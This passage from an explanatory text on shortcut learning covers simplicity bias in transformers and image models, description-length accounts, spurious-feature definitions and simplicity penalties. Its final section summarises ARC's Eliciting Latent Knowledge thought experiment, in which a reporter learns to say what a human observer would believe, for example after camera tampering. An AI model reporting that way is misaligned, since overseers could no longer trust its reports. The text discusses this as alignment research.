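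The gains were large on toy algorithmic tasks. Transformers with the learned parts mastered four-digit addition two to three times as fast as standard ones. Standard transformers trained to copy sequences of at most ten symbols failed completely on longer ones. The learned parts did better than the best existing remedy tested, though accuracy still fell as the sequences got longer. These benefits rarely carried over to other algorithmic tasks, where many of the specialised transformers did worse than the standard design.

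Learned nonlinear parts helped much less on language. On simple children's stories, they improved prediction of the next word or word fragment in eleven of twelve model sizes, usually by less than one percentage point. The gains were somewhat larger for computer code, and they transferred well between datasets. Standard transformers therefore seem close to a good compromise for text, but badly matched to arithmetic. The models were tiny by current standards, and Teney and colleagues accept that the differences may vanish with more data. The learned parts can also change preferences other than the one for simplicity, so the gains may not all come from allowing more complex functions. Some separate evidence indicates that simplicity bias itself can hold transformers back. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work that used transformers' extreme simplicity bias to construct noisy datasets they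 fail to learn.

In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) tested how the best strength of the preference for simplicity depends on the goal in larger image models. They used CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. In the ResNet-based models, they smoothed the ReLU units, which made the models relatively more sensitive to coarse patterns than to fine detail. They counted this as a stronger simplicity bias.

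A smoothed version of one ResNet, trained on CIFAR-10, correctly classified 92.3% of a separately collected set of pictures, up from 90.2% for the original. But its accuracy under a standard adversarial attack, which makes small changes to the pixels to raise the model's loss, was 26.6%, down from 41.2% for the original. Chang and colleagues found a similar conflict for most attacks of this kind, although very slight smoothing made a larger ResNet a little more robust.

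The effect of changing a model's simplicity bias also depends on how strong the bias already is. On iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs, the ResNet models had the best average score with slightly smoothed units. A vision transformer, which already had a stronger preference for coarse patterns, did best when that preference was weakened. These averages combine in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores, and one ResNet's out-of-distribution score fell slightly. The out-of-distribution tests also don't reverse a known spurious correlation, as a test with waterbirds on land would. The results therefore show that a stronger simplicity bias can help with some changes in the data, but they give little information about shortcuts.

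### Why the amount of training data matters

The best strength of the preference depends on the task, then, but for a given task it can also depend on the size of the training set. Marty and colleagues explain this with the same kind of sum that Goldblum and colleagues used to compress labels. They assume that a network ends up with whichever rule gives the shortest total description of the rule and the labels together, an idea known as the minimum description length principle. For a rule p and N training examples, the expected total in bits is

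L(p) + N × (H + D(p))

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule. H is the number of bits per label that even the best possible predictions would require, because the labels may be partly random. D(p) is the excess, meaning the additional bits per label that you need because p predicts less well than that. H is the same for every rule, so it can't affect the choice, and dropping it leaves

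cost of p = L(p) + N × D(p)

The total description length includes the rule once, plus the information needed to correct its predictions on every example. A rule that is short to describe but predicts less well will therefore give a shorter total on a small training set and a longer total on a large one.

In an example with invented numbers, three rules can be used to sort birds. The shortcut uses the background. It takes 100 bits to describe and has an excess of 0.30 bits per label, about what a feature that is correct 95% of the time would have when perfect prediction is possible. The robust rule uses the bird's shape. It takes 1,000 bits to describe and has an excess of 0.05 bits per label. The third rule also identifies which camera took the picture and uses that camera's particular mix of birds and backgrounds. It takes 10,000 bits to describe but has no excess, because it uses everything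 predictive in the training data. It fails on pictures from a new camera.

| Training examples | Shortcut | Robust rule | Rule that exploits the camera | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 1,050 | 10,000 | Shortcut |
| 3,600 | 1,180 | 1,180 | 10,000 | Tie: shortcut and robust rule |
| 20,000 | 6,100 | 2,000 | 10,000 | Robust rule |
| 180,000 | 54,100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Tie: robust rule and camera rule |
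| 1,000,000 | 300,100 | 51,000 | 10,000 | Camera rule |

The robust rule takes 900 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.25 bits per label, so its total description becomes shorter after 900 / 0.25 = 3,600 examples. The camera rule takes another 9,000 bits and saves a further 0.05 bits per label, so it gives the shortest total description after 9,000 / 0.05 = 180,000 examples. Below 3,600 examples, the preference for simplicity hurts because it favours the background shortcut. Between 3,600 and 180,000 examples, it helps because it keeps the network from using the camera.

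Changing the data moves these limits. If the training pictures came from more varied places, so that the background predicted the label less well and its excess rose from 0.30 to 0.55 bits, the robust rule would win from 1,800 examples onwards. If the cameras were harder to recognise and the camera rule took 20,000 bits to describe, the upper limit would rise to 380,000 examples. With the other numbers unchanged, the robust rule would never win if it took more than 8,350 bits to describe, because the network would go straight from the shortcut to the camera rule.

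### Testing the account on coloured digits

Marty and colleagues tested these predictions on the coloured and watermarked digits described earlier, which are labelled by whether the digit is at least five. In one environment, green digits are below five and red digits are five or above, and in the other the colours are reversed. The watermark identifies the environment, so a network that has memorised which watermarks belong to which environment can predict the label from the watermark and colour without using the digit's shape.

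They used two main setups. In the first, there was no watermark, three quarters of the images came from one environment, and the labels always matched the digits. Colour alone was right 75% of the time, while the digit's shape was always right but harder to learn. The account predicts that the network will switch from colour to shape as the training set grows. In the second setup, both environments were equally common, so colour by itself was useless. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels before choosing the colours, so shape could be right at most 85% of the time. Watermark and colour together still gave the label perfectly, but a network had to learn 100 watermark patterns to use them. Here the account predicts a switch from shape to the combination of watermark and colour.

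To make exact predictions, the researchers needed a value of L(p) for each feature. They shuffled all the other features so that a network could learn only the one they wanted to measure. Then they used a method called prequential coding, training new networks on larger and larger parts of the data and having each one predict the labels of the next part. The loss on these predictions falls as the training set grows, and adding up the amounts by which it exceeds the final loss gives an estimate of L(p). By this measure, a rule is simple if the network can learn it from few examples.

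They then trained ordinary networks on training sets of different sizes, with all the features present, and scrambled one feature at a time in the test images. They defined the switching point as the training-set size at which scrambling the second feature began to lower accuracy more than scrambling the first. Across experiments that varied the noise in the features and the number of watermarks, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. In the second setup, reliance on the digit's shape rose until the training sets reached intermediate sizes, then fell as the networks relied more on the watermarks.

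This strongly supports the account within its limits, but the measure of simplicity is less independent than it sounds, because the researchers obtained L(p) by training the same kind of network whose behaviour they wanted to predict. They showed that how quickly a network learns each feature separately predicts which feature it uses when several are available. That speed can depend on more than complexity in the everyday sense. A background that fills most of the picture may be quick to learn because it is so prominent, as in the experiments of Hermann and colleagues, and L(p) would then count it as simple.

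The account also assumes that a network uses either one feature or the other, but the real networks switched gradually and used a mixture near the switching points. In ordinary data, where many features are partly predictive and hard to separate, there may be no clear switch at all. The evidence comes from networks with two hidden layers and images of 32 by 32 pixels, because estimating L(p) requires training a new network for every size of training set. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, networks used a 95% reliable linear feature instead of a perfectly reliable complex one. That experiment would be worth repeating with much more data, because the account predicts that the networks would eventually switch to the complex feature.

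Pretraining, in which a network first learns from a large and varied collection of other data, could move both limits. Marty and colleagues suggest that it shortens the description a complex rule needs, because the network already contains part of that description. In the bird example, shortening the robust rule's description from 1,000 to 400 bits would lower the lower limit from 3,600 examples to 1,200. But pretraining could also make the cameras easier to recognise. If the camera rule took 2,000 bits to describe instead of 10,000, and the robust rule still took 1,000, the upper limit would fall from 180,000 examples to 20,000.

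Marty and colleagues also point out that limiting the amount of training data can act as a regulariser, since it keeps a network from learning complex rules that depend on the environment. Without data from a new environment, though, it would be hard to choose the right amount. In the bird example, accuracy on held-out pictures from the same cameras would improve when the network switched to the camera rule, so you could not use it to decide when to stop adding data.

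## What makes a feature a shortcut?

Held-out pictures could not reveal the camera rule, and *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit. Without a record of which environment each example came from, the inputs and labels are not enough to distinguish core features from spurious ones, however large the dataset is.

### One dataset, two explanations

The argument starts from a small example in which the label Y and two features, X₁ and X₂, are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The data come equally from two environments. In process A, X₁ causes the label and the label causes X₂. In process B, X₂ causes the label and the label causes X₁. The table shows how often each feature equals the label.

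| Process | Feature | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Both pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X₁ (core) | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| A | X₂ (spurious) | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| B | X₁ (spurious) | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| B | X₂ (core) | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Under either process, whether one feature matches the label tells you nothing about whether the other does, so you can multiply the pooled rates:

- both features match the label: 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375
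- only X₁ matches: 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125
- only X₂ matches: 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125
- neither matches: 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375

Both processes produce exactly these four probabilities. A method trained only on the pooled data therefore cannot distinguish the two processes, and any feature it picks is spurious under one of them. Environment labels would show which feature is spurious, because only that feature's reliability changes between environments.

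Lin and colleagues' theorem extends this to other data. For any distribution of inputs and labels that mixes several environments and contains core and spurious features, some other process produces the same distribution but has at least one of those spurious features as a core feature. More examples from the same sources can't help, since the theorem already assumes perfect knowledge of the distribution. But the theorem allows any alternative process, including very implausible ones, so a developer who can rule some of them out may still be able to tell the features apart.

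Lin and colleagues built two datasets of coloured handwritten digits. In CMNIST, the digit's shape is the core feature, like X₁ in process A, and colour is spurious, like X₂. In MCOLOR, colour is the core feature and shape is spurious, as in process B. In the test data, the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Knowledge of environments | Test accuracy on CMNIST | Test accuracy on MCOLOR |
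|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failure | None | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | Inferred from the data | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | True labels | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Standard training on the core feature alone | Not needed | 72.1% | 85.0% |

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which penalises features whose relation to the label differs between environments, did well on both datasets. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) first trains a standard model and uses it to guess the environments. This works if the standard model relies on the spurious feature. Standard training favoured colour in both datasets, so EIIL favoured shape in both, which was right for CMNIST but wrong for MCOLOR. Learning from failure, which gives more weight to examples that a biased model gets wrong, also did badly on one dataset.

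The strength of a feature's correlation with the label also doesn't determine whether the feature is a shortcut. *FiLoRA* (2026) measured the mutual information between features and labels, which is how much a feature reduces uncertainty about the label. In RAVDESS, a collection of recordings of actors expressing emotions, superficial visual features that the study classed as mostly spurious were about as informative as the actors' expressions.

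### Causes, effects and stable correlations

The data do not determine which features are spurious, so a definition needs another criterion, which has traditionally been causation. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it arises by coincidence or from a common cause, without either variable affecting the other. Lin and colleagues use a stricter version, in which only direct causes of the label are core features. This version is appealing because the relation between an outcome and its direct causes should stay the same when other parts of the world change.

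This version excludes a lot of good evidence. For example, the signs of pneumonia on an X-ray are effects of the disease, but doctors still use them to diagnose it. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt tested whether using only causes helps. They used 16 prediction tasks on tabular data, from areas such as health, employment and education, and relied on existing research to decide which features affect the outcome. When the task was to predict diabetes, education and past smoking counted as causes, while high blood pressure and high cholesterol counted as effects.

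In all 16 tasks, models that used every available feature were more accurate than models that used only causes of the outcome, both on familiar data and in a new domain, such as a different group of people. Giving the cause-only models features that are effects of the outcome also improved their accuracy in new domains. High blood pressure is therefore a spurious feature for predicting diabetes if core features must be causes, but not if they only need to remain useful.

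*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) objects that several of the causal features in Nastl and Hardt's study changed their relation to the outcome between domains, while some non-causal ones were stable. On this view, the assumptions behind causal methods failed in the study, so its results don't show how well causal features do when those assumptions hold. Nastl and Hardt largely agree. They don't dispute the theory, and in their simulations causal features did best only after a strong shift. Restricting a model to causal features seems most useful for protecting against large changes, and it can reduce accuracy when the changes are mild.

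### Changing one thing and keeping the rest

Another definition asks what would happen to the prediction if one aspect of the input were different. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, write Z for information that should not influence the prediction, and X(z) for the input as it would have been if Z had had the value z and nothing else had changed. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

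f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

If Z is the type of cuisine, changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a restaurant review should not change the predicted sentiment. The definition makes this requirement exact, but the analyst still has to choose Z. Veitch and colleagues say each analyst must judge whether a given dependence is spurious for the problem at hand.

Requiring counterfactual invariance can exclude a real cause of the label. Suppose a model predicts whether readers will find a product review helpful, and the analyst wants it to ignore the reviewer's sentiment. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which really is more helpful. A model that is counterfactually invariant to sentiment can't use the extra detail, even if it makes reviews more helpful on every website. Veitch and colleagues prove that an invariant model therefore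 doesn't always have the best worst-case performance. Under some further conditions, it does when the association between the label and Z, the attribute the model should ignore, is "purely spurious". This means that once you know Z and the parts of the input that Z does not affect, the rest of the input tells you nothing more about the label.

Counterfactual invariance cannot be checked directly, because nobody can observe the same review written by the same person in a different mood. But it has measurable consequences, which depend on the direction of causation. If a reviewer writes the text to explain a star rating, the label causes the text, and an invariant model's predictions should be independent of Z among examples with the same label. If readers vote on a review after reading it, the text causes the label, and the predictions should be independent of Z across all examples, provided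 that Z and the votes are linked through a common cause and the dataset was not selected on either.

These two conditions are generally incompatible, and enforcing the wrong one can make a model rely more on the shortcut. In one experiment, a language model had to predict from an Amazon review whether the product was tagged as clothing, without relying on the review's sentiment. The product category affects the text, so the first condition applies. Enforcing the second made the model more sensitive to swaps between positive and negative adjectives. It is not always obvious whether the label affects the text or the text affects the label. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, points out that a writer may have the label in mind before writing, while an annotator reads the text to choose the label.

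### Is every single-word clue spurious?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a definition that needs no causal model. In a "competency problem", no single feature carries any information about the label by itself. With two labels,

p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ

They argue that language understanding should be treated as such a problem, with single words as the features. "Amazing" occurs mostly in positive film reviews, but it can also follow a negation or be sarcastic, so a competent speaker would read the rest of the sentence. By this standard, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious.

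Real datasets easily break the rule. Gardner and colleagues imagine a writer who discards each negative example containing "amazing" with probability r and thinks of another. The share of positive examples among those with the word is then 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.1, the share is 52.6%. In 100 examples, nobody could distinguish this from chance, but in 10,000 it would be unmistakable. Collecting more data in the same way therefore makes more of these correlations detectable without removing any.

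Their statistical test flags many more words in SNLI, the caption-based inference dataset, than the familiar negations, including "for" and "to" as signs of a neutral label. The weaker correlations affect models too. When a model trained on SNLI was given only one word as input, the probability of the associated label was on average 8 to 15 percentage points higher for strongly flagged words than for words with low test scores.

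Eisenstein's reply uses the sentence "the pizza was amazing". If reviewers happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive sentiment, and both correlations are spurious by Gardner and colleagues' standard. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Other reviewers could also easily dislike pizza, but they are much less likely to routinely use "amazing" as an insult. The "pizza" correlation is therefore more likely to fail elsewhere.

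He also shows that a word can be uninformative by itself and still matter. Suppose four phrases are equally common: "was great" and "wasn't disappointing", which are positive, and "was disappointing" and "wasn't great", which are negative. "Great" and "wasn't" each occur equally often with both labels, yet changing either word reverses the sentiment. This requires an exact balance, which becomes vanishingly rare as the range of possible sentences grows. A feature must therefore correlate with the label to be spurious, but that correlation is far from enough to make it so. Eisenstein concludes that spurious features can't be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the subject.

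Negation words are a harder case than "pizza", because a model needs them. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) separates two properties of a feature. Its probability of necessity is the chance that an example would lose its label if you replaced the feature with something else that fits. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that an example with a different label would change to the label in question if you added the feature. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so a model should ignore it. "Not" is often necessary for a contradiction but rarely sufficient, so a model should use it together with the rest of the sentence.

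Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 minus its probability of sufficiency. They admit that, taken strictly, this makes nearly every feature in language spurious, since context can change almost any feature's effect. But the distinction between necessary and irrelevant features matters in practice. Removing information about a necessary feature from a model's internal representation significantly hurt its performance, whereas such methods work for irrelevant features.

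Necessary features are also hard to test for, because writing the test sentences introduces other changes. The HANS test set for word overlap, for instance, uses passives and other constructions that are rare in the MultiNLI training data. Joshi and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large, a bigger and better-trained version of BERT, was right on 56.2% of the non-entailment pairs in HANS but on 93.6% of the high-overlap, non-entailment pairs from MultiNLI itself. Some of the failures on HANS may therefore come from unfamiliar grammar rather than reliance on word overlap.

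### What the model is for

Gardner and colleagues accept that the word "amazing" is a useful clue for classifying film reviews. It is a distraction only if the goal is to build a machine that understands how people express sentiment.

Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined how researchers decide which correlations to call spurious. Of 287 papers about spurious correlations, only 12 used a causal definition. The most common reason for calling a correlation spurious was that it would not generalise to other data (126 papers). Other reasons were that it was irrelevant to the task (104), that it was harmful (80) and that a human would not use it (53). Some papers gave more than one reason.

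Concerns about generalisation and harm can lead to different judgements about whether a correlation is spurious. Online comments that mention minority groups are more likely to be abusive, because those groups receive more abuse. Bell and Wang describe this correlation as true and stable, so someone concerned only with generalisation has no reason to remove it. But a filter that relies on it will flag harmless comments in which people call themselves gay or lesbian. Someone concerned with harm would therefore call the correlation spurious, and measuring its stability further would not settle the disagreement.

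Researchers who agree that a shortcut is a feature that fails to generalise must still decide which data the model should generalise to. No correlation holds in every possible dataset, so requiring a model to generalise everywhere would make every correlation spurious. Ye and colleagues define a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label, although it does predict the label in the training data. Their definition therefore makes sense only relative to some other data, such as photographs from another city or another continent, and the choice of data can change which features count as spurious.

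### Ways to supply the missing information

Environment labels are often the easiest source to obtain, because a developer may already know when and where each example was recorded. *From Training to Deployment* (2026) notes that features that look equally important within one environment can differ when several are compared. Lin and colleagues derive environments from this kind of extra information, and they identify two requirements for their method. Each spurious feature's relation to the label must change across some division of the data, and the extra information must not help predict the label further once the core features are known.

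Both requirements can fail. In one test, the researchers predicted land cover from satellite data and used Africa as the new domain. Accuracy was 58.3% with standard training, 62.5% when the training data was divided by climate, and 66.1% when it was divided by location. Dividing by climate worked less well than dividing by location because climate helps to predict what grows in a place. In another test, models had to recognise smiles in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where smiling was correlated with gender. When the method could use only one other annotation to find environments, its worst test accuracy was 47.6%, the same as for standard training. With seven annotations it rose to 67.3%, below the 75.0% that IRM achieved with environments based on gender.

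Having many environments doesn't help if they are alike. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a number γ to measure how much the spurious features shift between environments. If γ is zero, the core features can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. In one of the settings the paper analyses, the number of examples needed is proportional to 1/γ², so halving γ quadruples the data required. Data from a few diverse hospitals may therefore be more useful than data from dozens of similar ones. Zhou and colleagues also construct cases in which an exhaustive search would find the core feature but no fast algorithm could, provided that a related search problem is as hard as they assume. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that ordinary datasets are this difficult.

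Group labels, which record the spurious feature, are more direct but take more work, because someone must suspect the feature and then annotate the examples. Shortcuts that nobody suspects go unlabelled. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) add in *Out of Spuriousity* that people can't label some features at all, such as image frequencies that networks use but the human eye doesn't notice.

Automatic substitutes are less reliable. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that correction methods usually worked less well with inferred group labels than with true ones. Another common substitute treats the training examples that a standard model gets wrong as the ones without the shortcut. Le and colleagues object that the model may get them wrong for other reasons, and that a model which fits its training data perfectly gets none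 wrong. The standard network trained on the waterbirds fit its training data perfectly, so this method would have found no examples without the shortcut.

A language model can also make the judgement. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) takes candidate features that pass two earlier tests and has a language model decide whether each one measures the quality of a piece of work or only its context or how someone captured or selected it. The paper checks the procedure with planted artefacts and with spurious variables already found by hand. Using a model saves labour, but people still have to write the definition in the prompt, and the answer depends on it.

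For images, annotators can mark the regions that a model should use or ignore. Bell and Wang recount that the pneumonia network had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place in the corner of chest X-rays, and that its placement differed between hospitals. Marking the lungs would have excluded the token. But drawing regions takes time, and which regions are relevant depends on the available labels. In Bell and Wang's example, a photograph labelled "tench" in ImageNet, a large image collection, shows an angler holding up the fish. Only the fish counts as relevant, because the labels don't include "angler". Regions also can't separate features that occupy the same pixels, such as the colour and shape of a digit.

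Edited pairs of examples can make that separation. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes edits that should leave the label unchanged, such as swapping one actor's name for another, from minimal edits that should reverse it. The first kind shows whether a model relies on an irrelevant feature, and the second shows whether it responds to relevant ones. Swapping names automatically is easy, but changing only the sentiment of a whole document is harder to automate, so people often have to write those edits. Their edits can introduce new patterns, much as HANS introduced unfamiliar grammar. Veitch and colleagues also cite evidence that models may not generalise well from such examples.

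A developer can instead supply a bias-only model, which is built or limited to capture the shortcut and little else, such as a hypothesis-only classifier for language inference. This approach doesn't need labels that identify the shortcut in each example, but the developer must know which part of the input or which kind of model isolates it. If the bias-only model also learns something useful, training against it can discourage the main model from using that too. Negation words carry this risk because a hypothesis-only classifier relies on them, and a good main model also needs them.

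The option that takes the least work is to assume that shortcuts are simple, so that any small or briefly trained model can serve as the bias-only model. This requires no annotation or prior knowledge of the shortcut. It suits CMNIST, where the easy feature, colour, is spurious, but fails on MCOLOR, where colour is the core feature. It would also miss complex shortcuts such as the watermarks in Marty and colleagues' digits.

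## Why is it hard to write a penalty on simple patterns?

If most shortcuts are simple, you might add a term to the training loss that penalizes simple solutions. Clark and colleagues thought it "not obvious" how to do this, but they didn't explain why. Such a penalty needs a measure of simplicity that a computer can evaluate throughout training. The penalty must also respond to the model's use of a particular pattern, not just to the model as a whole, and it must not discourage simple patterns that are correct.

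### Measuring simplicity

Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function, seems the natural measure of simplicity, but no algorithm can compute it. To confirm that a program is the shortest, you would have to run every shorter one to see what it does, and some never stop, with no general way to tell which. The value also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes it by at most a constant that is the same for all functions, but the constant can be large. If recognising a background takes 100 bits in one language and a bird's shape takes 1,000, a language with a built-in instruction for bird shapes could reverse the order.

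Compression methods give an upper limit on a function's complexity, which is more useful for penalising complexity than for penalising simplicity. Pushing the limit down forces the true complexity to stay below it, but training can push the limit up by writing an equally simple function in a way that the method can't compress. For example, training could put random numbers in units that don't affect the network's output.

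In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) built a differentiable measure for transformers that estimates how many bits it takes to transmit the network's weights. Weights that cluster around a few values take fewer bits. The researchers proved that, as the network's resources grow, the shortest total description of model and labels comes within a constant of the theoretical optimum.

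Their test task was parity, which means deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. A transformer with weights set by hand took about 870 bits to describe and was always right, even on test strings outside the range of lengths used in training. A transformer trained from random weights to minimise the same objective took 2.8 million bits and scored 60.4% on those strings, compared with 56.4% for standard training. All three networks fit the training data perfectly. The hand-set weights scored better on the objective, but standard optimisers didn't find that solution. A penalty based on this measure would therefore partly reflect how well the optimiser had worked.

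Other measures look only at the function's outputs. One is frequency content, but Teney and colleagues found it delicate to compute and used total variation instead. They drew lines between pairs of training examples and added up the changes in the output f from one point to the next:

TV = average over lines of |f(x₂) − f(x₁)| + |f(x₃) − f(x₂)| + …

Teney and colleagues measured total variation along 200 lines with 100 points each. They first subtracted the linear trend between each line's two end values, so that a linear model scores zero. The results closely matched those of a frequency-based measure. Total variation is differentiable almost everywhere, so it could serve as a penalty, although they used it only to analyse models. Each evaluation would take 20,000 runs of the network. Distances between examples differ across datasets, so the values are not comparable and the weight of the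 penalty would probably need tuning for each dataset.

Sensitivity measures how easily a small change to the input changes the answer. For inputs made of 0s and 1s, it is the number of digits that would change the answer if flipped one at a time. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) describes this as a discrete version of smoothness and notes that it is closely related mathematically to other measures, such as the depth of a decision tree. Gradient descent can't optimize the count directly because it changes in whole steps, but smooth estimates exist. *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2018) adds one such estimate to the training loss as a weighted term. That term is meant to make networks less sensitive, so a penalty on simplicity would need the opposite sign.

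The codelength that Marty and colleagues used comes from sequential prediction. If pᵢ is a network trained on the examples before number i, and p_N is the final network, then

L(p_N) ≈ Σᵢ [log p_N(yᵢ | xᵢ) − log pᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

A penalty based on the extra loss that builds up before the network has learned the rule is hard to optimize, because that loss is measured over a whole series of training runs, not from one set of weights. Computing its gradient would mean differentiating through all those runs. Isolating a single feature by shuffling the others also requires knowing what the features are.

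| Measure | What it needs | Could training differentiate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity | The shortest program for the function | No |
| Bits needed to encode the weights | A coding scheme for the weights | Yes, but optimisers missed the simplest solution |
| Frequency content | Outputs along many lines, split into waves | In principle, though it is delicate to compute |
| Total variation | Outputs at many points between training examples | Almost everywhere, at the cost of many extra runs |
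| Sensitivity | The effect of small changes to the input | Not the count itself, but smooth estimates |
| Codelength from sequential prediction | Repeated retraining on data that isolate a feature | Not in practice |

A function can also be simple by one of these measures and complex by another. Parity has a very short program, but its sensitivity is as high as possible because flipping any digit reverses the answer. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) reports that transformers trained on part of a function's inputs tend to generalize to the remaining inputs with a less sensitive function, especially when the training set is small. For transformers, low sensitivity therefore seems a better guide to what they will learn than program length. A penalty based on program length would discourage parity as too simple, even though transformers struggle to learn it.

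Geirhos and colleagues make a similar point with an analogy from linguistics. Speakers tend to save effort, for instance by saying "plane" for "airplane", but how easy a word is to say depends on the anatomy of the speech organs and the languages the speaker already knows, as well as on the word's length. Similarly, what is easy for a neural network to learn depends on its architecture and training data, so a measure of simplicity that leaves these out may not match what is easy for the network.

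### A score for the whole function

Suppose you had a perfect measure. It would still give one score to the whole function, and a model can raise that score without giving up the shortcut. To illustrate this with an invented model, let s be a shortcut with the value +1 or −1, and let the model predict the label from the sign of f = s. Now add a small wave that depends on an irrelevant input z between 0 and 1:

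f = s + 0.1 × sin(2πkz)

Along a line on which z runs from 0 to 1, the added term contributes 0.4 × k to the total variation, where k is the number of waves. With k = 20, that is 8, while the shortcut contributes at most 2. The model's output still lies within 0.1 of +1 or −1, so every predicted label stays the same. If z is evenly spread, the usual logistic loss rises by only about 0.0005. Reversing s still reverses every prediction. A penalty on low total variation would therefore be much smaller, even though the model relies on the shortcut exactly as before.

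Other measures have the same problem. Replacing the wave with small values from a table of 1,000 random bits would add roughly 1,000 bits to the Kolmogorov complexity. You could try to prevent this by measuring only the predicted labels, which the added term doesn't change. But labels change in jumps, so this measure would have no useful gradient. If it used points between training examples, as total variation does, the model could also raise it while still relying on the background. A point halfway between two photographs is a blend that nobody will ask the model to classify. The model could change its answer many times among such blends and still classify every real picture by its background.

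Ordinary training can also produce complex functions that rely on a shortcut. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, the networks that used the less reliable linear coordinate had presumably memorised many of its exceptions. Memorising exceptions makes a function more complex without making it use the better features.

Adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist adversarial attacks, changes another property of the whole function. When Shah and colleagues tried it on their synthetic data, the networks became somewhat more robust by combining several simple features, but they still ignored all the complex ones. Models of equal complexity can also behave differently. On photographs of house numbers, Teney and colleagues found models with the same total variation but different accuracy.

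A penalty on the shortcut itself would have to compare the model's predictions with the shortcut feature, s. Someone would have to specify s, since inputs and labels alone can't identify it. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) accept that this extra information is necessary, but they show that a developer can supply it after training by choosing among several models that use different features.

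### Simple patterns that are right

A penalty on simplicity would also discourage patterns that a good model needs. In visual question answering, a model receives a picture and a question about it. If the question begins with "How many", you know without looking at the picture that the answer should be a number. Clark and colleagues use this example to show that a simple pattern can legitimately rule out some answers even when it can't solve the task. But in some datasets the answer to such questions is nearly always "2", and a model that has learned to say "2" has learned a shortcut. Both patterns are very simple and depend on the same two words, so no measure of complexity would separate them reliably.

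The right strength for such a penalty also depends on the amount of data. In the invented bird example from earlier, a rule cost L + N × D bits: its description length plus its excess over N labels. A penalty on simplicity could work like a refund of 90% of the description length, which gives

cost = 0.1 × L + N × D

The network now switches from the background shortcut (100 bits) to the robust rule (1,000 bits) after 360 examples instead of 3,600. But it also switches sooner from the robust rule to the rule that exploits the camera (10,000 bits), after 18,000 examples instead of 180,000. So the penalty would help with 1,000 training pictures, where the network would use the bird instead of the background, but hurt with 50,000, where it would use the camera instead of the bird. And if the refund were more than 100%, each extra bit of description would improve the network's score, so there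 would be no limit to how complex it could usefully become.

To set the right penalty on simple patterns, a developer would need to know how complex the shortcut and the core feature are and how well each predicts the label. A developer who knew all that could more easily penalise the shortcut directly.

### The same problem in AI alignment

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, encountered a similar problem in its 2021 report *Eliciting latent knowledge*. In the report's thought experiment, an AI system predicts what a camera will show in a room containing a diamond. A second component, the reporter, answers questions about what the system knows, such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases where they know the right answer.

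Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in training. The "direct translator" looks up the answer in the predictor's internal model of the world. The "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ if a thief tampers with the camera, and then only the direct translator is right, so the human simulator has learned a shortcut. Because both reporters fit the training data, ARC looked for a penalty that always favours the direct translator.

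ARC's first idea was to penalise complexity, whereas researchers who study shortcuts want to penalise simplicity. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a direct translator only has to find a few human concepts inside the predictor. But if the predictor represents the world very differently from people, for example as atoms or fields, the direct translator could be the more complex of the two. Both penalties depend on a guess, which can be wrong, about whether the bad solution is simpler or more complex than the good one.

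Penalising computation time could favour the direct translator, because it can reuse the predictor's work while the human simulator must reason through everything again. But looking things up in a huge predictor also takes time, so simulating a person could be faster if the training questions require only easy human reasoning. ARC considers this counterexample weaker than the one against penalising complexity, because harder training questions might restore the direct translator's advantage.

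Another penalty would apply to reporters that depend on variables the predictor computes late. The human simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor computes last, while the direct translator can answer once the predictor has worked out what happens to the diamond. This penalty fails if a thief first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and steals the diamond later. Once the thief has tampered with the camera, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain whether it really is. A reporter that answers as soon as it can predict what people will believe therefore avoids the penalty but gives the wrong answer.

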